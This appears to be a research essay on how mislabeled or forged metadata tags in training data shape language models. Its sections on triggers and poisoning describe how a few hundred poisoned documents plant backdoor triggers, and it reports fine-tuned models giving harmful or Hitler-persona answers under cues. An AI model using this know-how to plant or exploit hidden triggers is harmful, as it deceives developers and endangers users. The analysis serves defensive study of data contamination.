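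Their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its original concept score after an automated attack that searched for prompts to suppress the concept it had been set to express. Two other models of similar size that received the concept in an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. Splicing may not be responsible for this robustness. In tests with smaller models, it raised the concept score at the strongest setting by about 12% but made little difference to how well the models withstood the attack.

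None of these experiments corrupted any of the training signals. Castillo and colleagues compute the signals from the segment the model must predict, so the signals should rarely describe a completely different text. The meanings they attach to the features are less certain. They used a language model to select the features that were clear enough to keep, and when they checked 150 features by hand, they agreed with about 80% of its selections.

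Splicing could make wrong tags more harmful, as a simplified example shows. Suppose Reddit and Wikipedia are the only kinds of document and equally common, each segment has its own tag, and 1% of the tags are wrong. The text so far is clearly from Reddit, but the next segment is tagged Wikipedia. If documents never change kind, the tag must be wrong, and an ideal model continues with Reddit text. If 15% of the boundaries are spliced, 7.5% of Reddit segments lead into Wikipedia text. The segment after a Reddit segment is then correctly tagged Wikipedia about 7.4% of the time and wrongly tagged Wikipedia 0.9% of the time, so an ideal model follows the Wikipedia tag with a probability of 89%. It therefore follows most of the wrong tags that it would have rejected without splicing. In such a conflict, the tag is more likely right than wrong as long as the error rate is below 7.5%, half the splicing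 rate.

### Why cleaner tags protect the remaining errors

The same trade-off applies when a developer makes a tag more reliable. Training then favors relying more on the tag, so when the tag is still wrong, contrary text does less to correct the error.

Suppose a source has made 1,000 statements. Every false one conflicts with other text that is 99 times as probable if the statement is false as it is if the statement is true. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model that knows the source's error rate η still gives a false statement this probability of being true:

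(1 − η) / (1 − η + 99η)

| Error rate (η) | False statements per 1,000 | Probability the model gives each of being true | Expected false statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1% | 5.0 |
| 30% | 300 | 2% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 8% | 8.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% | 0.9 |

The last column counts a statement as accepted in proportion to its probability. Reducing the error rate from 50% to 10% raises the expected number of accepted falsehoods from 5.0 to 8.3, because there are a fifth as many false statements but each is about eight times as likely to be accepted despite the contrary text. If that text is L times as probable when a statement is false as when it is true, the expected number peaks at an error rate of 1/(1 + √L), about 9% here, and falls as the error rate drops further. Stronger evidence lowers the peak and moves it to a lower error rate. When L is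 10,000, the peak is 0.1 accepted falsehoods per thousand statements, at an error rate of about 1%.

Cleaning the tag is still worthwhile at every stage. As the error rate falls from 50% to 10%, the number of true statements rises from 500 to 900, and the tag gives the model stronger evidence that each one is true. But cleaning a very noisy source only partway may increase the number of its falsehoods that appear in the model's answers. The finding at α = 0.95 supports the mechanism, since the model absorbed false definitions despite contrary evidence. It doesn't show whether the total number of absorbed falsehoods rose or fell as α increased.

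The calculation assumes that the tag is as reliable in use as it was in training. Suppose an application puts the wrong tag on 50 of every 1,000 prompts, and the text of each of those 50 favors the correct kind by 99 to 1. An ideal model that trained on tags with 0.1% errors would follow the wrong tag in about 45 of the 50 cases. A model that trained on tags with 5% errors would follow it in about 8. The first model is better for a user who deliberately supplies a tag to override the text. If the application assigns tags automatically, its error rate matters as much as the training data's.

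## Does a small forged share act through triggers or through average drift?

Suppose a tag covers 10 million documents and 250 of them are forgeries. The contamination share η is 0.0025%, so under the mixture law the average frequency of any behavior can change by at most 0.0025 percentage points. Even if every forged document contained an insult and no genuine document did, only one in 40,000 texts the model writes under the tag would contain one. A developer who read a thousand samples would have a 2.5% chance of seeing even one case.

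The right prompt can still make the model follow the forgeries. Suppose a phrase appears in all 250 forgeries but in only 10 genuine documents. The phrase is then a million times as probable in a forgery as in a genuine document. Of the 260 documents that contain it, 250 are forgeries, so by the prompt-weight formula the model should follow them about 96% of the time when the phrase appears in a prompt. This holds only if the model has learned those 250 documents among 10 million, an assumption built into the formula.

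| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | Weight of the forged documents at η = 0.0025% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% |

A forged share this small can create a strong trigger but almost no average drift. If the forged documents all contain a rare phrase, they concentrate their influence on the few prompts that contain it. Otherwise, the same influence spreads over so many prompts that nobody would notice it. The limits from malicious-noise theory don't rule out a trigger, because they apply to a classifier's average error, not its error on one rare input.

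### Prompts that act as triggers by accident

A request can act as a trigger even if nobody planted one. Hubinger and colleagues want to use a human-author tag to get excellent research, but a request for excellent research may favor AI-written text mislabeled as human. Suppose that 0.1% of the documents under the tag are AI-written, and that work of the requested quality makes up one in 100 of those but only one in a million of the human documents. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, which raises the weight on the AI-written documents from 0.1% to 91%. If no human could have written such work, every matching document under the tag is AI-written, and an ideal model would always imitate those documents, however small η is.

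This calculation works only if some misfiled documents contain work of that quality. If none do, the result depends on how the model generalizes.

A planted phrase has no effect until someone puts it in a prompt, and ordinary users are unlikely to type it. But users will keep asking for a model's best work. If such requests act as an accidental trigger, they can noticeably change the model's behavior across real users' prompts, even when the average change over the tag's own documents is tiny.

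No experiment has tested this with author tags, but there is evidence that a shared subject can act as a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of dangerous recipes, all for fish or seafood, and safe recipes, all for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were dangerous, the model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were harmful or hostile. The figure was 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip and zero for one who was bored on a road trip.

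The recipes contained no special phrase, and none of these questions was about food. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents it takes to teach a model a planted trigger. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of a larger model's data.

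| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600 million parameters | Share of tokens, 13 billion parameters | Did the trigger work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | No |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Yes |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Yes |

Souly and colleagues reported the shares for 250 documents, and the others are scaled in proportion. They judged success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and considered an increase of 50 a noticeable breakdown. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the models wrote coherent text without it.

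A second set of experiments tested a different behavior, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on. The attack needed more of these documents when they were packed densely into the same training steps, perhaps because poisoned text has to appear in a certain number of separate steps. Similar-looking phrases, tested as a control, rarely made the model switch languages. In the one poisoned model checked, accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point.

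The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to make the trigger work.

Both pretraining behaviors are simple and abrupt, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. They report that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, and that their pretraining triggers no longer worked after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

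No 2026 study appears to have replicated the 250-document result. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the related question of whether poisoned pretraining text can make an agent carry out an action after all its later training. Earlier work had tested only what chatbots write.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

The prompt-weight formula explains why more clean data didn't protect the larger models. If no genuine document contains the trigger, the forged documents are the only evidence of what should follow it, no matter how many genuine documents are added. An ideal model would follow the forgeries after seeing one, but real models needed more than 100. The formula doesn't predict that threshold, which reflects how much repetition real models need to learn the association.

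A limit on the error rate is therefore a poor safeguard against triggers. At an error rate of 0.01%, a tag with 10 million documents has 1,000 misfiled ones, and a tag with a billion has 100,000. To keep the number below 100, the developer would need an error rate under 0.001% for the first tag and under 0.00001% for the second. But a thousand accidental errors are much less dangerous than 250 coordinated forgeries, because documents misfiled by accident seldom share a rare phrase.

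In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, however, the biographies' share of the training data mattered more than the number of times the model saw them. A trigger is one short rule, whereas the biographies contain many separate facts that have to share the model's limited capacity. Planting a rule might therefore require a certain number of documents, while planting a large body of false facts might require a certain share of the data. This is conjecture, since the trigger and biography experiments differ in other ways.

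Gibberish may also be unusually easy to attach to a trigger. A model trained on ordinary text has a very high loss on every random token, so each poisoned document has a strong effect on training. A well-written AI article under a human tag has a much weaker effect because its loss is far lower. Learning to produce such articles after a particular phrase could take many more than 250 documents.

It is also uncertain whether the result extends to much larger training runs. StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash on about 66 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.0000024% of the text.

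A metadata tag resembles a trigger that the developer plants on purpose, since both are short strings that determine what kind of text follows. If models need about as many examples to learn a tag as to learn a trigger, they may learn little that is specific to most of the web addresses in Gao and colleagues' corpus, because each of those addresses covers too few documents. Nobody has tested whether tags require the same minimum number of examples as triggers.

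### Biased answers without a trigger phrase

Other experiments changed how models answer plainly worded questions. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them to be helpful and harmless. In one experiment, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens favored one side in each of 100 comparisons, 50 between products and 50 about facts. In the factual comparisons, the poisoned text always supported the wrong answer, such as that California is larger than Texas.

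After post-training, the models leaned toward the favored answers on questions that weren't in the poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues call this a global change because it can affect any user who asks about a poisoned pair. But all the test questions were about those pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' answers to other questions changed.

Here the topic of the question can act as a trigger. The poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, or roughly a million for each of the 100 pairs. Ordinary web text probably contains far less that directly compares two particular brands of printer. The poisoned text could therefore be most of the training text about a pair, although it was only a thousandth of the corpus.

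Zhang and colleagues also tested real triggers, which made models trained on 0.1% poisoned text write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, even after post-training. Without the trigger, these models wrote no more gibberish than unpoisoned ones. The effect persisted at a poisoned share of 0.001% (about a million tokens) but was not clearly present at 0.0001% (about 100,000 tokens). This range is consistent with Souly and colleagues' experiments, in which poisoning failed with 100 documents (about 170,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (420,000 tokens). The agreement is only rough because the documents in the two studies differed in length and form.

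A trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests stopped working as intended after safety training, although the models often produced incoherent text when it appeared. So even an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can't be sure that a trigger will have the intended effect in the finished model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured brand preferences at three poisoned shares. The poisoned models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on text that favored one brand of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then checked, on 20 new questions and answers about the same pair, whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring that brand. Unpoisoned models did so 52% to 55% of the time before instruction tuning.

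Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can estimate how many poisoned tokens were in each model's training data. The table shows two of the five model sizes before instruction tuning.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poisoned share | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
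| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 points |

The two models shifted by similar amounts when trained on about the same number of poisoned tokens, even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of ten. The other sizes fit this pattern less well. A 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points with about 520,000. Graf and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the number of poisoned tokens also matters for changes that need no trigger phrase.

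An 11-point shift at a share of 0.001% is far more than the mixture law allows on average, but it doesn't violate the law because the score covers only questions about the poisoned pair. The test also counts only which of two answers is more probable. Unpoisoned models were close to evenly split, so small changes in probability could reverse many of the results.

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it reduced the increase from 11–19 points to 2–3 points across all three shares. Like Zhang and colleagues, Graf and colleagues report results only for the targeted pairs, so neither study provides evidence of drift across unrelated topics.

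### Medical misinformation and nearby topics

Alber and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the targeted topics in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, with medical misinformation making up 0.5% or 1.0% of the text. They then had the models complete short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand.

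The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the targeted concepts and about medical concepts the misinformation had not targeted. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes the researchers as calling the second result surprising.

This looks like average drift, but the effect may still depend on the prompt's subject. Suppose a tenth of a corpus is medical text and medical misinformation makes up 1% of the corpus. About a tenth of the medical text is then misinformation. A model could give that misinformation a weight of around 10% when prompted about any medical concept, targeted or not, but would give it almost none when prompted about football. The spread to other concepts therefore doesn't prove that the models generalized from the false articles.

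Alber and colleagues also tested much smaller shares, using vaccine misinformation. According to a review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. If this is a relative increase and one completion in ten was already harmful, the rise is about half a percentage point. Under the mixture law, the rise across all text could be at most 0.001 points, so here too the effect must be concentrated on relevant prompts.

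The wording of the vaccine prompts may have contributed. Several of the openings Alber and colleagues list for these tests mention dangers, risks or side effects. Articles against vaccines probably use such words more often than ordinary medical text, which would raise the likelihood ratio. A patient worried about side effects might use the same words, so the prompts are realistic, but the results may overstate the effect on neutral questions.

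The models' scores did not change on standard benchmarks, which included medical exam questions as well as general language tasks. Even a benchmark on the relevant subject can therefore miss harm that appears in free text.

None of these studies shows a small poisoned share changing a model's behavior on every subject. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring general drift. It describes models of four sizes trained with gibberish or language switching at several poisoned shares, and its scaling curves use only clean text. These curves can show whether poisoning makes a model worse at predicting clean text, but they can't reveal a trigger that the text doesn't contain.

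### Broad changes from narrow data

A few documents could also have a wide effect if the model generalizes broadly from them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior that appears on prompts outside the fine-tuning domain, produces content outside that domain and doesn't merely reflect a loss of ability.

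Additional fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment.

The mixture law doesn't cover such changes, because the model produces behavior that its training documents don't contain. In principle, a small forged share could therefore cause more average drift than η. Tice and colleagues' experiments showed that pretraining text about AI can change behavior more broadly, but those documents dealt directly with how AI systems behave. Fine-tuning experiments have measured how much bad data it takes to cause such changes, but their results vary widely.

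*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's technical performance and safety both fell sharply when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also finds that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. But Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment on standard questions even when 90% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation.

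They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
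| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment still appeared under the coding prompt when only 5% of the data was insecure code. With harmless conversations mixed in, the misalignment mostly appeared only when a cue was present. For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference under the coding prompt. The prompt-weight formula would predict this if the coding format was much more common in the insecure examples than in the harmless ones. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the insecure examples' weight would be 96% at a share of 20%, leaving little room for it to increase. Dubiński and colleagues didn't fit this formula to their data, and on some questions misalignment was highest at an intermediate share.

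This may also help explain why the studies disagree about how much bad data matters. A model can learn to limit bad behavior to prompts that resemble the bad examples if those examples look different from the good ones. If they look alike, the bad behavior should appear across ordinary prompts. This explanation is conjecture, because the studies also used different datasets and measures.

A cue can still trigger misalignment after further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But after 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions asked with the coding prompt, ten times the rate without it. Tests without the cue would probably have missed this remaining misalignment.

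The smallest of these shares, 5%, is 2,000 times the 0.0025% in the opening example, and fine-tuning examples come after pretraining and are diluted by much less text. In another dataset that Dubiński and colleagues used, 90 of 3,090 examples, about 2.9%, carried the unwanted behavior. Those 90 examples presented the assistant as Hitler and shared a formatting instruction, which became the trigger for that persona. It is unknown whether a few hundred documents in pretraining could cause a similarly broad change.

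### Behavior that spreads between similar tags

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which resembles metadata tagging, on the 90-example dataset. During fine-tuning, they put a fixed instruction before each example of unwanted behavior so that the model would associate the behavior with the instruction.

The training instruction told the models to adopt an unexpected character. Most of them identified themselves as Hitler almost every time they were given it, and rarely or never without it. In some runs, the persona also appeared when the prompt told the model never to adopt an unexpected character, or when the prompt shared only a few words with the original instruction. The effect varied greatly between training runs, with one such prompt producing the persona anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

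If metadata tags work the same way, forged documents under one tag could affect another tag with similar wording. A tag such as "not written by AI" might bring out some of what the model learned under "written by AI", because the two share most of their words. But when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different instruction, only prompts very close to it had an effect, so the effect on other tags may be small.

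### What each kind of error is likely to do

The documents in these experiments had no provenance tags, so the following expectations combine the experimental results with the mixture law.

If 250 random errors occur among 10 million documents, the misfiled documents will seldom share a rare phrase or topic, so they are unlikely to create a trigger. Average drift also stays below 0.0025 points. Random errors become important when η is large enough to cause substantial average drift.

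Class-dependent errors can produce both average drift and accidental triggers. If a publishing system puts human bylines on AI drafts, the mislabeled documents share the habits of AI writing and may well make up 1% or more of the documents under the human tag. Ordinary outputs should change roughly in proportion to η, but requests for work that humans seldom produce will shift the model's output much more strongly toward the AI drafts. Such requests also become more dangerous as AI systems improve, even if the labeling error rate stays constant.

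Labeling errors that depend on a document's content should cause less average drift, because the mislabeled documents resemble the genuine ones. But if the errors cluster on one subject, they could dominate the model's responses to prompts about it, as poisoned text may have done in the experiments on brands and medicine.

A few forged documents under a common tag could much more plausibly create a trigger or bias answers on a narrow topic than cause average drift. But a forger may be able to choose a rarer tag. If the same 250 forgeries go under a tag with 1,000 genuine documents, η rises to 20%, and one in five texts the model writes under that tag could follow the forgeries without any trigger.

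## What can training and sampling do about wrong tags?

A developer who can't find every wrong tag can still limit the damage by leaving doubtful tags off, correcting for a known error rate during training, exaggerating the tag's effect when sampling, or confining what the model learns from some documents to a removable part of the model. These methods work much better against common accidental errors than against forged tags.

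### Leaving off doubtful tags

In the earlier corpus, 5% of the documents came from trusted authors, and a rule that tagged all of them plus 1% of the rest gave the trusted tag a contamination share of 16%. Suppose a stricter rule tags only 70% of the trusted documents but only 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million documents, the tag now covers 35,000 trusted documents and 475 others, so η falls to about 1.3%. The developer marks everything else "unknown".

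The stricter rule removes 95% of the false documents but also 30% of the genuine ones. It raises the tag's authority from 1.7 to 4.3 nats, so canceling the tag takes about three sentences that each favor the misfiled documents four to one, compared with little more than one under the looser rule. The stricter rule probably reduces general skill only slightly, since Gao and colleagues' model kept most of its gain with more than half of its text marked "unknown".

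To apply such a rule, the developer needs a score that ranks documents by how likely their tags are to be right, such as a classifier's confidence. The score can also change what the tag means. If the score depends on finding a byline in a newspaper's staff list, personal blogs drop out, and the model learns to write like a newspaper whenever a user asks for a human author.

The stricter rule does not remove confident errors. If 250 forgeries pass both rules, their share of the documents with the trusted tag rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, because fewer genuine documents pass the stricter one. Nor does it prevent accidental triggers. If a request is 10,000 times as probable among the misfiled documents as among the correctly filed ones, the misfiled documents get a weight above 99% under either rule.

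### Tag dropout and graded tags

Tag dropout reduces contamination only if doubtful documents lose their tags more often than others do. Dropping a tenth of the trusted tags at random would remove about 5,000 true tags and 950 false ones, leaving η at 16%. Fan and colleagues use dropout to keep their model usable without tags, and guidance requires it for the same reason.

A developer can also keep the doubtful tags and say how doubtful they are. Suppose the looser rule accepts everything that the stricter one accepts. Together they sort the corpus into three groups:

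| Tag | Genuine documents | Other documents | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human, verified" | 35,000 | 475 | 1.3% |
| "human, probable" | 15,000 | 9,025 | 38% |
| "unknown" | 0 | 940,500 | – |

A user who needs human text asks for the verified grade. The model still learns from the other 15,000 genuine documents, under a tag that separates them from most of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model could also learn from the text how much to rely on each grade. Giving the two grades unrelated names would be safer, in case behavior spreads between similar tags.

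In *Soft Curriculum for Learning Conditional GANs with Noisy-Labeled and Uncurated Unlabeled Data*, Katsumata, Vo and colleagues (2023) tested a graded method on image generators. In one experiment, only 20% of the images had labels, with 10% label noise. An extra classifier trained alongside the generator and predicted a label for every image. The researchers averaged this prediction with the given label, so a picture labeled "dog" but classified as a cat counted as half of each. They also gave an image less weight if the classifier's confidence was low, which reduces the influence of images that belong to none of the known classes.

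Their method scored 206.7 on a class-by-class measure of image quality, where lower is better, and the best of 15 alternatives scored 218.0. The method also labeled the unlabeled images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from correcting wrong labels. Applied to text, the weighting would make borderline genuine writing rarer under the tag and give full weight to a convincing forgery.

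### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often each kind of document receives each tag, training can account for the errors. The usual tool is a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a document of kind i receives tag j. With two tags and a flip rate of ρ in both directions, the entries are 1−ρ for the right tag and ρ for the wrong one.

Na and colleagues credit Patrini and colleagues (2017) with two ways of using this matrix to train classifiers. One of these, forward correction, applies the matrix to the classifier's prediction before comparing it with the recorded tag. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a document is human-written, and 20% of the tags are flipped. The predicted chance that the document is tagged "human" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Training compares the recorded tags with this 74%, so wrong tags at the expected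 rate no longer pull the 90% estimate down.

Backward correction uses the inverse of the matrix to reweight the losses. At a flip rate of 10%, a document tagged "human" has its loss as a human document weighted by 1.125 and its loss as an AI document weighted by −0.125. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2. The weights cancel the errors on average, but large positive and negative weights make training unstable. Negative weights are a particular problem for a language model, because it can lower a negatively weighted loss without limit by making the document less and less probable.

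Forward correction carries over to text more easily. Let m(x | tag) be the model's probability for document x if the tag is right. For a document that carries the "human" tag, the developer would replace the usual loss with

−log [(1 − η) m(x | human) + η m(x | AI)]

The loss for documents tagged "AI" has the same form. With unlimited data and correct contamination shares that add up to less than one, both losses are lowest when m gives the uncontaminated distributions. The model is fitted to the mixture in the training data, but a user who asks for "human" gets only the human part. Training takes more compute because each document requires two predictions, one per tag.

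No published study appears to have tried this loss on metadata tags. It would probably have trouble with long documents, where the two predictions can differ by many nats. The loss then treats such a document as belonging entirely to the tag that fits better, so a model that sorts documents badly early in training might keep reinforcing its mistakes.

### Robust image generators

Thekumparampil and colleagues applied forward correction to generative adversarial networks. Their generator produces an image for a requested class. They then corrupt the requested label with the same error probabilities as the training labels. A second network compares real images and their noisy labels with generated images and their equally noisy labels. The generator does best when its images match the class requested before the corruption. The table gives the share of generated MNIST digits that matched the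 requested class.

| Wrong labels | Standard training | Inverse-matrix correction | Robust, matrix known | Robust, matrix learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 86.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 28.8% | 10.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 48.9% |

Standard training follows the mixture law closely, and the robust method removes nearly all the damage even when up to 70% of labels are wrong. The inverse-matrix correction is excellent with 20% wrong labels but no better than chance with 70%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% wrong labels, agreement rose from 34% under standard training to about 70% with the robust method, compared with 75% for a generator trained on correct labels.

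A model that learns the matrix during training can attach the classes to the wrong names. With two tags, a flip rate of 10% fits the data exactly as well as a flip rate of 90% with the meanings of "human" and "AI" swapped. This happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and Thekumparampil and colleagues prevented it by starting training from a matrix in which the right label was the most likely. A developer therefore needs to be confident that most tags are right, even if the exact error rate is unknown.

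Thekumparampil and colleagues also used the finished generator to correct the training labels. For each image, they chose the class under which the generator could most closely reproduce it. When half the labels were wrong, this reduced the error rate to about 11% in a sample of 500 images. But it mislabeled 7% of the images when all the original labels were correct. A developer whose tags are 99% right would do better to use such a method to find doubtful tags than to overwrite them.

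### Reweighted diffusion training

Na and colleagues developed a similar correction for diffusion models. At each step, they estimate how likely the partly noisy image is to belong to each class, given its recorded label. The model makes a separate prediction for each plausible class, and training compares the average of these predictions, weighted by the class probabilities, with the correct answer. The separate predictions then approach those of a model trained on correct labels. The method needs a transition matrix and a second network that predicts recorded labels from noisy images.

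With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly wrong, reweighting improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, calculated separately for each class, from 30.5 to 15.9. Correct labels gave 10.2, so reweighting undid about 72% of the damage. An estimated matrix worked as well as the true one, with a score of 15.8. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller classes, reweighting improved the score only from 100.0 to 93.2, compared with 67.0 for correct labels. Errors in rare metadata tags may be similarly hard to repair.

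Cleaning the labels first sometimes helped much more than reweighting. Na and colleagues ran an existing label corrector on the CIFAR-100 data and then trained normally. With random errors, this scored 67.5 (lower is better), almost as good as training on correct labels. When the errors instead turned each class into one similar class, the corrector alone scored 78.9, reweighting alone 73.1, and both together 76.6. AI drafts under a human byline resemble this second kind of error, so a cleanup method that works on random errors may not work on them.

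Results with naturally occurring errors were weaker. Na and colleagues trained on a million clothing photographs from websites, about 62% of them correctly labeled, and estimated the matrix from 25,000 images with checked labels. The score for overall image quality, where lower is better, improved from 6.67 to 4.94. But the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images rose only from 46.5% to 47.8%, so the images matched their labels only slightly better.

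Both robust methods assume that errors depend only on the class, but natural errors may also depend on what an image shows. Forgeries are a worse problem, because the matrix has no row for them unless the developer knows that they exist as a separate kind. For example, a matrix that describes how AI articles get human tags doesn't cover 250 documents with a planted phrase.

### Working backward from two contaminated tags

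With only two tags, a developer can calculate the uncontaminated behavior from a model trained in the ordinary way. Let A and B be the true distributions of human and AI text, and let Ã and B̃ be what the model learned under each tag. For equally common tags with a flip rate of ρ,

Ã = (1 − ρ)A + ρB
B̃ = (1 − ρ)B + ρA

Multiplying the first line by 1−ρ and the second by ρ, then subtracting, removes B and leaves (1−2ρ)A. Therefore

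A = ((1 − ρ)Ã − ρB̃) / (1 − 2ρ)

In the earlier example with a 10% flip rate, 7.8% of the texts under "human" and 54.2% of those under "AI" ended with a summary. The formula gives (0.9 × 7.8 − 0.1 × 54.2) / 0.8 = 2.0%, the true figure for human text.

The calculation is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. A developer who assumed a rate of 5% would get 5.2%, and one who assumed 15% would get −2.1%, which is impossible. Even with the right rate, dividing by 1−2ρ magnifies errors in the learned distributions. The table shows the effect of errors of about one percentage point in the figures for both Ã and B̃.

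| Flip rate (ρ) | Typical error in A | Error if both are off in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 1.25 points |
| 30% | 1.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 3.6 points | 5 points |
| 45% | 7.1 points | 10 points |
| 49% | 35 points | 50 points |

Thekumparampil and colleagues' proof contains the same factor. It shows that the distance between the generated and true distributions is at most the distance between their noisy versions times a number that depends on the matrix. For two tags with equal flip rates, that number is 1/(1−2ρ).

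The formula also suggests a way to filter individual texts. The developer lets the model write a text x under "human", calculates its probability under both tags, and keeps it with probability

1 − ρB̃(x) / ((1 − ρ)Ã(x))

If human and AI texts never coincide, this filter discards every AI text. At a flip rate of 10%, it also discards about 1% of the human texts. But a forgery that appears only under the "human" tag has B̃(x) = 0, so the filter always keeps it. The filter is untested, and it requires accurate probabilities for whole texts. If a model's estimate of the log-probability difference between the two tags is off by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the error over a thousand tokens is 10 nats, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

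### Guidance

Guidance needs no estimate of the error rate, only the model's predictions with and without the tag. Fan and colleagues draw each token with a probability proportional to

P(token | text) · [P(token | text, tag) / P(token | text)]^γ

At a strength of γ = 1, this is ordinary sampling under the tag. Higher values favor tokens that the tag makes more probable.

Applying the same formula to whole texts shows how it affects misfiled documents. Suppose that 5% of a corpus carries a tag, η is 10%, and genuine text occurs only under the tag. In the first case, the misfiled documents are ordinary text like the rest of the corpus, and in the second, they are forgeries unlike anything outside the tag.

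| Kind of text | Share under the tag | Share of the corpus | Ratio | Share after guidance at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, first case | 90% | 4.5% | 20 | 99.2% |
| Misfiled ordinary text | 10% | 95.5% | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| Genuine, second case | 90% | 4.5% | 20 | 90% |
| Forged | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 10% |

Guidance multiplies each share under the tag by the ratio raised to the power γ−1, here its square root, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Ordinary text almost disappears because it is common outside the tag and so has a low ratio. The forgeries are as specific to the tag as the genuine documents, so their share stays at 10%.

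Guidance can increase the share of forgeries in the output. If half of the genuine text in the corpus has no tag, the ratio for genuine text falls from 20 to 10 while the ratio for forgeries stays at 20. At γ = 1.5, the forged share rises from 10% to almost 14%. Leaving off doubtful tags helps against accidental errors, but it can therefore make guidance worse against forgeries.

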